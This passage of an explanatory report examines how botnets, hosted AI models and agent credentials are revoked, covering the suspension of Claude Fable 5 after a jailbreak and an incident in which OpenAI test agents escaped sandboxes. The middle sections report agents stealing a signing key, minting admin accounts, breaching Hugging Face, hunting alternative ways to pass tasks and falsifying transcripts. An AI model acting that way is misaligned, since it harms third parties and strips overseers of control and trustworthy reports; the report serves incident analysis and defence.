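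Kimwolf, a more recent example, mainly infects Android TV boxes, which its operators use to flood websites with traffic. In March 2026 police seized the command servers of Kimwolf and three similar botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports an arrest in May. In August CyberScoop reported that Kimwolf was still running. Its developers had released a new version in February, before the seizure.

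The new version is designed to survive another takedown. It finds its command servers through names recorded on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. Police can seize an ordinary domain through the company that registered it, but no company can delete an entry from the ledger. Unit 42, the research group that analyzed the new version, also found a backup address on Tor, a network that hides a server's location.

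Defenders can disrupt a botnet even if it uses a blockchain. The operator of Glassworm, which infected software developers' computers, published server addresses in transactions on the Solana blockchain and had three other command channels. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* reports that defenders disrupted all four together in May 2026. The addresses stay on the ledger permanently, but they are useless if the servers they lead to are gone. However, the operator can recover any bot that still reads the ledger by publishing a new address.

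The largest recent takedown came on November 12, 2026, when police in nine countries acted against three malware services. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that police seized 235 servers and 257 domains. They also cleaned 681 websites that had been spreading one of the three, Gootloader. Police had already taken servers from another, the password stealer StealC, in June, and they dismantled 102 more in November. It is too soon to know whether any of the three will recover.

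Repeated takedowns may still reduce the harm. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that flooding attacks have become less frequent, partly because of police action, but more intense. Even after a botnet's operators are gone, other people can restart it. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) describes a server that held Moobot's source code and records of recent attacks two years after a US court authorized the botnet's disruption.

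### Removal against copying

Mozi is a peer-to-peer botnet that infects routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023 someone sent it a kill switch, a program that removed Mozi from a device and took its place. Nobody has established whether Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities sent the kill switch. Many people described the result as a complete takedown.

In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen looked for Mozi again in 2025. Over ten months they found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, close to what other researchers had counted in 2019 and 2022. Nobody seemed to be running it. The newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022, and no new versions or commands appeared during the study.

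Half of the infections ended within 10.44 hours, and the average was 48.82 hours. But every infected device carries a full copy of the program and tries to pass it on, so new infections replaced the old ones. At that average, a steady population of 12,501 needs roughly 6,000 new infections a day. The supply of vulnerable devices wasn't running out. At one internet provider in Pakistan, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 after early September 2025, possibly because customers had connected old equipment.

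A simple calculation, which doesn't come from any of these studies, gives the condition for eliminating a program that copies itself. Suppose that defenders remove each copy with probability *p* every day, and each copy that survives the day makes *r* new ones. If there are *N* copies in the morning, the average number the next morning is

*N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *r*).

The population shrinks only if (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) is less than 1, which means *p* must be greater than *r*/(1 + *r*).

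| New copies per survivor per day (*r*) | Share that defenders must remove each day |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | More than 1% |
| 0.1 | More than 9% |
| 1 | More than 50% |
| 3 | More than 75% |
| 9 | More than 90% |

If each survivor makes one copy a day, defenders have to remove more than half the population every day to shrink it. Even if they removed 40% a day, the population would still grow by 20% a day. Defenders can also reduce *r* by fixing the flaw that lets the program spread. Conficker finally declined after it had infected most of the machines it could reach. By then it was spreading so little that even slow, unorganized cleaning removed copies faster than new ones appeared.

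Removing most copies is also easier than removing all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and a single sweep removes each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that the sweep removes them all is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, and on average ten copies survive. If each copy then makes one new copy a day and nobody removes any, there are more than 1,000 again within a week. To have a 50% chance of removing all 1,000 in one sweep, defenders would need about a 99.93% chance of removing each copy.

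If defenders repeat the 99% sweep every day and each survivor makes one copy between sweeps, the chance that none is left rises to about 82% after the second sweep and 99.6% after the third. Defenders therefore need to keep their access to the copies after the first sweep. The substitute server for Coreflood kept that access by responding every time an infected computer contacted it for commands.

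The calculation assumes that every copy is equally easy to remove, but the copies that survive one sweep are likely to be the hardest to reach in the next. They may be on devices that are switched off, behind a firewall, or never updated. In the Mozi study, 83 devices stayed infected and connected the whole time the researchers were mapping the network. About 71% of the others had listed at least one of those 83 as a contact.

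The copies' chances of removal also depend on each other when defenders send one command to all of them. A valid command that reaches all 1,000 copies can stop them at once, but if the copies reject its signature, they all keep running.

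## Hosted models: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organizations that use it to find and repair software security flaws as part of a program called Project Glasswing. That Friday, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using either version, and by late evening Anthropic had switched both off for all customers worldwide. Both models returned on July 1.

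Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable has stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that check each conversation and block requests that look useful for a cyberattack. A serious jailbreak, or way of getting past these safeguards, could give anyone the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos users.

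### From launch to shutdown

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11 because he was concerned that people could jailbreak the new models. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but failed.

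The table shows what happened next. The times come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and copies of two public notices on the monitoring sites Pulsetic (*We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026) and Pingoru (*Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia*, 2026).

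| June 12, Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud business announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions |
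| About 10:00 pm | Users have lost access to Fable |

The whole shutdown took less than five hours from the letter, whereas DigiCert had needed nearly five days to revoke its faulty certificates.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It would apply until Commerce sent another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*.

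Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Even a list of its customers' nationalities would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that requests also arrive through companies' internal tools and autonomous agents, so one American account can carry requests from foreign staff. Anthropic therefore chose hard-fail and blocked everyone. If it had blocked only known foreign users, it would have risked penalties for those it missed.

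Two weeks of negotiations followed. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies. After Anthropic added a new classifier, the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Classmethod's *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた* (2026), a Japanese developer's test, found Fable working again on Amazon's cloud on July 1.

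### Why it worked at once

Fable and Mythos were hosted models, so once the servers stopped accepting requests, customers had no local copy to keep running or modify.

Only a few organizations had to cooperate in the suspension. Anthropic could close its own service, but Amazon had to cut off access for customers who used the models through its cloud, and GitHub had to remove Fable from its programming assistant, Copilot. All three are American companies subject to US orders. The shutdown was also easy to reverse because nobody had deleted the weights.

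Agents that used Fable could keep running on other models. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), from the trade newsletter The State of AI, reports that running sessions began to fail and that new requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. GitHub (2026) told Copilot users that Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models were still available. The software company Cosmic automatically moved all its customers' Fable agents to Opus 4.8. According to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, these agents had "zero downtime" and would stay on Opus after July 1 unless the customer switched them back.

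These agents lost a model but kept their tasks, tools and credentials. Withdrawing the model was enough if the danger lay in Fable's skill at hacking, but it would not have stopped an agent that was already doing something harmful. A payments agent that was paying false invoices could have kept paying them with Opus 4.8.

The shutdown also couldn't recall anything Fable had produced since June 9. If someone had used a jailbreak to write attack code on June 10, they still had the code, just as someone who has copied a film keeps the copy after AACS LA revokes the player.

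### The legal instrument

The Export Administration Regulations govern what American companies may send abroad. Under them, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately notifying it that it needs a license to export a particular item. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Greenberg Traurig describes the Anthropic order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

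Anthropic didn't need a license when it launched the models on June 9. The letter created that requirement, and Anthropic then lacked the license it needed. Strictly speaking, the government therefore didn't revoke a license.

The rules probably did not allow this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which use he had in mind. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

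The larger question is whether using a model remotely is an export at all. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if it "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department bureau that runs the export rules has said potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

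The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with reconstructing source code, which programmers write, from object code, which computers run. That reconstruction is laborious but possible, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the rules but less reassuring about the risk, since Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories distilled its models.

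Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis is at least plausible. A control on weights would fit the rules best, but it would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users, who never receive the weights. It might also lock out researchers who could fix the problem. Some answers, such as those needed to build tools for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology themselves, but that would justify blocking all foreign use only if the safeguards couldn't stop those answers. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use. Its supporters evidently thought existing law didn't go that far.

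Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable, sued the government on June 23. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). As with Nayara, a valid license from the supplier did not help once the supplier had stopped the service. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order. The government lifted the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted but did not settle whether the order had been lawful.

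### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the day after the shutdown. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. Sacks described the result of the jailbreak as a working cyber weapon and said the administration had imposed the export control reluctantly. Another official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

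Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. In its June 12 statement, it described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known.

On June 30, Anthropic reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

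Both sides accept that someone got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much that person gained. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far the result exceeds what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique scores close to zero on the first criterion, and withdrawing Fable took almost no capability away from attackers.

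Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models it had compared, so others can check the result. The government gave much less detail. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He did not describe the evaluation, and said another part of the department carried out such assessments. Officials may also have worried that one successful jailbreak meant worse ones would follow. That worry would justify withdrawing every capable model, since Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

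### Was the order arbitrary?

The government had not published a test that a model must pass or a level of risk that would lead to a shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government had in effect created an arbitrary licensing system for AI that acts only after a model is in use. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, what evidence he had, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Unless the government explains what it requires, a company can't know how to end its suspension. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

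Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Sacks denied any connection. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners. That makes a vendetta against Anthropic less convincing, although OpenAI received a request before general release and Anthropic received an order afterward.

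Transformer also argues that the government wanted Fable offline for everyone and used the rule on foreigners because it knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. On the 1 pm call, officials demanded that Anthropic take both models down completely, which supports this argument. Americans lost access too, although the rule didn't mention them. If Transformer is right, the government used the rule to force a shutdown it might not have had the power to order directly.

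Even if a government misjudged Fable, it could still be right to want the power to stop a deployment. A dangerous model can harm people who never agreed to use it, and its developer earns money from keeping it available. Speed also matters. DigiCert warned its customers, and one of them had a restraining order within a day. If a model really could help strangers attack a power grid, a day's delay might be too long. Officials may also have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while it still works.

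Anthropic accepts much of this. Days before the order, Amodei had called for a legal power to block deployments that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. A government could keep a technique secret and still disclose the standard it uses to judge that technique. It could also stop a model immediately and still have to show a judge its evidence within a few days. Kessler told the House committee that other departments don't necessarily review letters of this kind as they do license applications, so the order may have avoided even the government's usual internal checks.

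### What customers and governments did next

The shutdown alarmed governments that depend on American AI. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the case as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology, and European officials renewed calls for "AI sovereignty", according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

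Officials in Washington shifted their emphasis to checking models before release. An executive order of June 2 had already directed agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days early. On June 30, Anthropic promised to expand such access and let officials test its safeguards. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow this process, which makes the system sound less voluntary. Anthropic launched the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on September 1, according to its *Release notes* (2026).

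The State of AI advised businesses to test a second supplier and noted that contracts offered little protection against a government order. Some founders argued that the only real safeguard was to run open-weight models themselves, and the Chinese developer MiniMax advertised its M3 model as one that nobody could switch off centrally. These opinions and marketing claims come from the first two days of the suspension and don't show how many companies moved to other models.

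Any firm that did move to a backup model would make later revocations harder. If the backup is another American hosted model, the government can send a second letter and stop that one within hours too. A foreign company's hosted model is outside the government's direct control. If the firm runs downloaded weights on its own servers, there is no service to cut off, and officials would have to find the firm and persuade or force it to stop. That would protect the firm from justified orders as well as arbitrary ones. Similarly, some Windows users who feared license enforcement turned off automatic updates and so missed the tool that would have removed Conficker.

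## Agent credentials: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

When Anthropic switched off Fable, Cosmic's agents moved to another model and kept their credentials. Cancelling an agent's credentials instead leaves the model running but makes the services it depends on refuse its requests. In July 2026 OpenAI tried this on research agents running on its own machines. The agents regained internet access within three days, and OpenAI took until July 29 to shut down the last version it found of the models mainly responsible.

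### How an agent gets access

The simplest credential is an API key, a long secret string that a service gives to a customer. The customer's agent sends the key with every request, and the service checks it against a list of valid keys. Many keys have no expiration date, so a forgotten copy keeps working until someone deletes the key from the list.

Tokens usually last for minutes or hours. OAuth is a common standard for issuing them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the main way to authorize agents that use the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools. Typically, a person approves what the agent may do, and an authorization server issues an access token for the agent to present. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent exchanges for a new access token when the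 old one expires.

A service can check an access token in two ways. It can query the authorization server at every request, so the token stops working as soon as the server deletes the token's record. Or the token can contain the agent's permissions and an expiration date, signed by the authorization server. The service then checks the signature with a public key it already has, without contacting the server.

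Offline checking is fast and keeps working if the authorization server fails, but it can't detect that someone has revoked the token. If the payments agent's token lasts an hour and the firm revokes it after ten minutes, the agent can still make payments for the remaining fifty minutes. Stigaview's *SRG-APP-000990-API-001680*, a copy of a security requirement for software interfaces, suggests keeping a list of revoked tokens or making tokens short-lived. Each service needs an up-to-date copy of the list, as with certificate revocation lists.

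| Credential | How to revoke it | What can still work afterward |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The service deletes it from its list | Nothing, once all the service's machines have the new list |
| Token that the service looks up | The authorization server deletes its record | Nothing, from the next lookup |
| Signed token checked offline | The issuer waits for it to expire or sends every service a list of revoked tokens | The token, until it expires or the list arrives |
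| Refresh token | The authorization server stops accepting it | Access tokens the agent already has |
| Token delegated to a sub-agent | The issuer cancels it separately or ties it to the parent's token | Tokens the sub-agent has passed on |
| Signing key | Every service stops trusting it | Accounts that someone created with forged tokens |

The signing key is the most serious loss. Whoever has it can create a token with any name, permissions and expiry date. Revoking forged tokens one at a time is useless, because the thief can make another in a fraction of a second. Giving tokens short lifetimes doesn't help either, as in the eMudhra case.

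The owner has to replace the signing key and get every service to reject tokens signed with the old one. This also cancels the legitimate tokens, so if 3,000 agents hold them, all 3,000 need new ones at once. A service that refreshes its copy of the public key only once a day could keep accepting forgeries for up to 24 hours.

Services that look up each token are better protected, provided the authorization server records every token it issues. A forged token has no record, so the lookup fails. Chrome similarly refuses certificates that are missing from the public logs.

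### Revocations in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The tests ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet. The agents shared a credential for an internal package server, from which they could install software. They ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and the research model was responsible for most of the intrusion that followed. The dates in this table come from a technical report by OpenAI.

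| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 5 | OpenAI takes the package server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests, using a rebuilt server |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again by another route |
| July 13 | The intrusion at Hugging Face ends; agents steal the package server's signing key |
| July 19 | Agents use the stolen key to issue themselves new administrator credentials; an alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
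| July 20 | OpenAI removes 22 administrator accounts that the models had created |
| July 23 | Staff report that all work using the research model's family has stopped |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds one more checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family and shuts it down |

OpenAI acted on July 5 because the agents' activity had overloaded the package server and made it unavailable. While restoring it, staff found an unauthorized administrator account. They revoked the agents' credentials, stopped giving the shared credential to new tests, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the server.

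OpenAI doesn't report that the revoked credentials ever worked again, but the agents no longer needed them. The agents regained internet access within about a day of the tests resuming. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also began exchanging messages through the rebuilt server using requests that required no login, so there was no credential to revoke.

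OpenAI couldn't revoke some of the credentials the agents used next. On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials already exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. The credentials belonged to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and only Hugging Face or those users could revoke them.

Over the following days, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and collected more credentials there. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It did not yet know whose agents they were.

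At OpenAI, the stolen signing key stayed valid for six days. Earlier agents had left it, along with the code for making tokens, in a part of the package server's storage that anyone on the network could read. The agents that used the key on July 19 were running on a different unreleased model, so shutting down only the first model on July 13 would still have left the key available to them.

### What failed

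OpenAI did not know everything it needed to revoke. The agents had created accounts, obtained tokens and copied a key, and cancelling staff-issued credentials did not affect any of these. On July 9, for example, the rebuilt server issued agents tokens valid for a year. Those tokens didn't give the agents administrator rights, but short token lifetimes protect a system only if every part of it enforces them.

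Information about the agents was also scattered. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff responding to a separate alert traced it to a test in which agents were using the package server as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

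The two companies then investigated the same agents separately. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke Hugging Face credentials it had found among the agents' files. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI's server name and an outside account that the agents had used also appeared in both investigations.

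The most consequential mistake was probably restarting the tests on July 7. OpenAI had some reason to think it had solved the problem, since it had removed the shared credential, blocked the route it knew about and rebuilt the server. It was also running the tests for safety, to find out what the models could do before deciding which safeguards they needed.

But the restart gave the same kind of agents the same kind of task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task looked for other ways to pass, and cancelling a credential didn't change that. An ordinary program usually stops with an error when its token is revoked, but these agents looked for another way in.

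### What finally worked

On July 19, OpenAI began stopping the agents themselves. It ended the tests, blocked new ones from starting and cut the research machines' connections to outside networks. It then stopped work on the whole model family, moved the weights to restricted storage and deleted the copies it found in their original locations. It also wiped the compromised machines and began rebuilding their cluster.

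These measures didn't require a complete list of credentials. An agent can't use a hidden token if its process has stopped, and nobody can start another copy from weights they can't open. Rebuilding a machine also removes accounts that nobody has found. OpenAI took so many steps at once that its report can't show which were necessary, but the July 19 attack suggests that stopping the first model without replacing the signing key would not have been enough.

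Even then, OpenAI had trouble finding everything. Staff reported on July 23 that all work using the model family had stopped. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and use of the research model and its derivatives, so the first report may have been incomplete. OpenAI found the last checkpoint, which carried little traffic, on July 29. Zhu and Wang's category "indeterminate" would have better described the July 23 shutdown.

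The process took 24 days from the first revocation on July 5. That may be an unfair measure, because OpenAI was then trying to secure a server and had not yet decided to withdraw the model. It took about ten days from the evening of July 19, when staff began stopping the tests.

Both figures are high for a developer that had the weights, owned or rented the machines and needed no customer's permission. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff had been using the research model. Anthropic shut Fable off in under five hours, but it only had to close a public service. OpenAI had to find research jobs and saved copies throughout its own systems. The search would have been harder for a developer whose weights were on customers' machines.

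For these tests, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. In its later experiments, the instructions and software it normally supplies to customers reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often a commercial agent would evade revocation, but better evidence about how hard revocation becomes once an agent does.

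OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that caused a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this hard-fail rule, the June 27 test might have been stopped. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. The company says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but that estimate comes from running the system on an attack OpenAI already understood.

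### The outside investigation

OpenAI let outsiders check part of this account. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work.

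Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The July 5 revocation had therefore not contained the agents.

The investigation found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine, and that activity on the message board fell sharply late on July 13. The intrusion may have ended because of Hugging Face's revocations, but it may also have faded because fewer agents were running.

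The researchers did not examine OpenAI's response or anything that happened after July 13, and they had not seen its technical report. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the July 5 revocation, the 22 administrator accounts and the shutdown dates. The company had reasons to play down its mistakes, but it probably did not invent the delays or the late discovery of a checkpoint, because both are embarrassing.

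The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents altered records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Both claims could be true if they refer to different records. But a team listing every credential an agent has obtained should use the issuing servers' records rather than the agent's own transcript.

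### Standards for agent identity

Many of these failures would be familiar to anyone who manages employees' logins. OpenAI's agents had shared one credential, and nobody had replaced a signing key after it was stolen. In a blog post on agents, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly described many of their identity problems as ones that have troubled login systems for decades.

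NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Earlier that month, NIST had published a paper by Booth and colleagues that asked the public how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and it received over 600 responses. The conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) shows that NIST's project to demonstrate working answers was still being planned in November.

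NIST has moved faster on tokens in general. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that NIST (2026) completed guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover how federal cloud systems issue, verify and revoke tokens. Łaskawiec (2026) writes in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* that an earlier draft recommended automatically replacing signing keys and being able to revoke specific tokens. KPMG adds that the draft encouraged organizations to list their signing keys, and that separate guidance for AI agents would follow.

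Automatic key replacement might have prevented the July 19 forgery. If the package server had changed its signing key every day and rejected tokens signed with old keys, the key stolen on July 13 would have been useless within a day. The agents might have stolen the next key too, but they would have had to break in again, giving OpenAI another chance to notice.

Another protection ties each token to a private key held by the program meant to use it. The program must prove it has the key whenever it presents the token, so a token copied from a public web page is useless on its own. This might have protected the 14 Hugging Face users. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, explains that the protection fails if an attacker can run code inside the legitimate program, which can then produce the proof. The protection also doesn't stop a token's rightful holder from using it after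 they should have lost access.

#### Registries

A registry is a list of the agents an organization has approved. ABT Labs proposes recording each agent's owner, its status, the systems it may use, and the actions it may take. An agent without an entry would get no credentials. Comparing the registry with the accounts on a server would quickly reveal accounts that agents had created for themselves, such as the 22 at OpenAI. A registry can also help establish which agent took an action, which matters for legal responsibility.

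The list is only useful if services refuse agents that aren't on it, and few organizations have a complete list. In August Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government still had no unified system across its agencies for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The FIDO Alliance and GLEIF, a foundation that oversees identification codes for companies, are working on the related problem of proving that an agent has authority to act, according to McConvey's *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* (2026).

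#### Chains of delegated agents

Revocation is harder when agents delegate work. NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group that works on software identity, warns that revoking a parent agent doesn't automatically cancel the credentials it has passed to sub-agents. The group also says no universal standard exists for immediate revocation.

Short lifetimes may not solve this. Suppose every token lasts an hour, and an agent with a valid token can get a new one-hour token for a sub-agent. The firm issues the payments agent a token, then immediately decides not to renew it. Near the end of the hour, the agent gets a new token for a sub-agent, which does the same for another sub-agent near the end of its own hour. With three levels of sub-agents, access can last almost four hours. Without a limit on levels, it can continue indefinitely.

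A simple remedy is to make every delegated token expire no later than its parent. The whole chain then ends within the first hour, however many levels it has. To end it sooner, the issuer needs a record of which token came from which, and services need to check that record before acting. Zhu and Wang's ledger does this for payments.

*Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, would at least make it simpler to order a revocation. It describes a single request for an authorization server to revoke all tokens belonging to a named user or other account holder. The request must include proof of who sent it, since anyone who could forge one could lock out legitimate users.

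#### The services that have to check

An authorization server can cancel its own records, but other services may keep accepting tokens they have stored or can verify offline. The Shared Signals Framework, whose final version the OpenID Foundation approved in September 2025, lets one service warn others about a revocation. According to API Evangelist, a proposed IETF framework for agents would use these warnings. Services "MAY" subscribe to them, and those that receive one "SHOULD" drop their stored tokens. Because subscribing is optional, a service can comply with the proposed framework and never receive the warning.

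NHI Mgmt Group also notes that outside companies may respond to such warnings more slowly than an organization's own systems. A service that checks an agent's permission only at login could let the agent finish a long task after losing that permission. Checking before every action prevents this, but it makes each action depend on another server and can interrupt legitimate work halfway through.

Services may not have adopted the standards that exist. In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between the detailed controls that users and agents expect and what organizations have put in place. The SCIM standard, one of the candidates in NIST's paper, could remove an agent's identity from many systems at once, but only if they support it. SCIM also doesn't authenticate agents or decide what they may do, so each system still has to enforce the change.

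Booth and colleagues limit NIST's first project to agents inside a business, because the business has more control over those agents and the systems they use. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. The agents that Hugging Face faced came from outside and used its users' real credentials. A registry at OpenAI would not have helped Hugging Face recognize them, because an agent that has a person's key can look like any other program that person runs.

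## Open-weight models: withdrawn releases and self-copying in tests

OpenAI took about ten days to shut down a model family that ran only on machines it owned or rented. The developer of an open-weight model can't find every copy, because strangers hold copies on machines it doesn't know about. The developer can delete the files it published and ask other websites to delete theirs. Developers have tried this several times since 2023, and copies have survived each time.

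### Releases that developers took back

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial license. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an account of the leak, a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan a week later. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people who have a file send pieces of it to others who want it. No central server holds the file, so Meta had no single company to ask to remove it.

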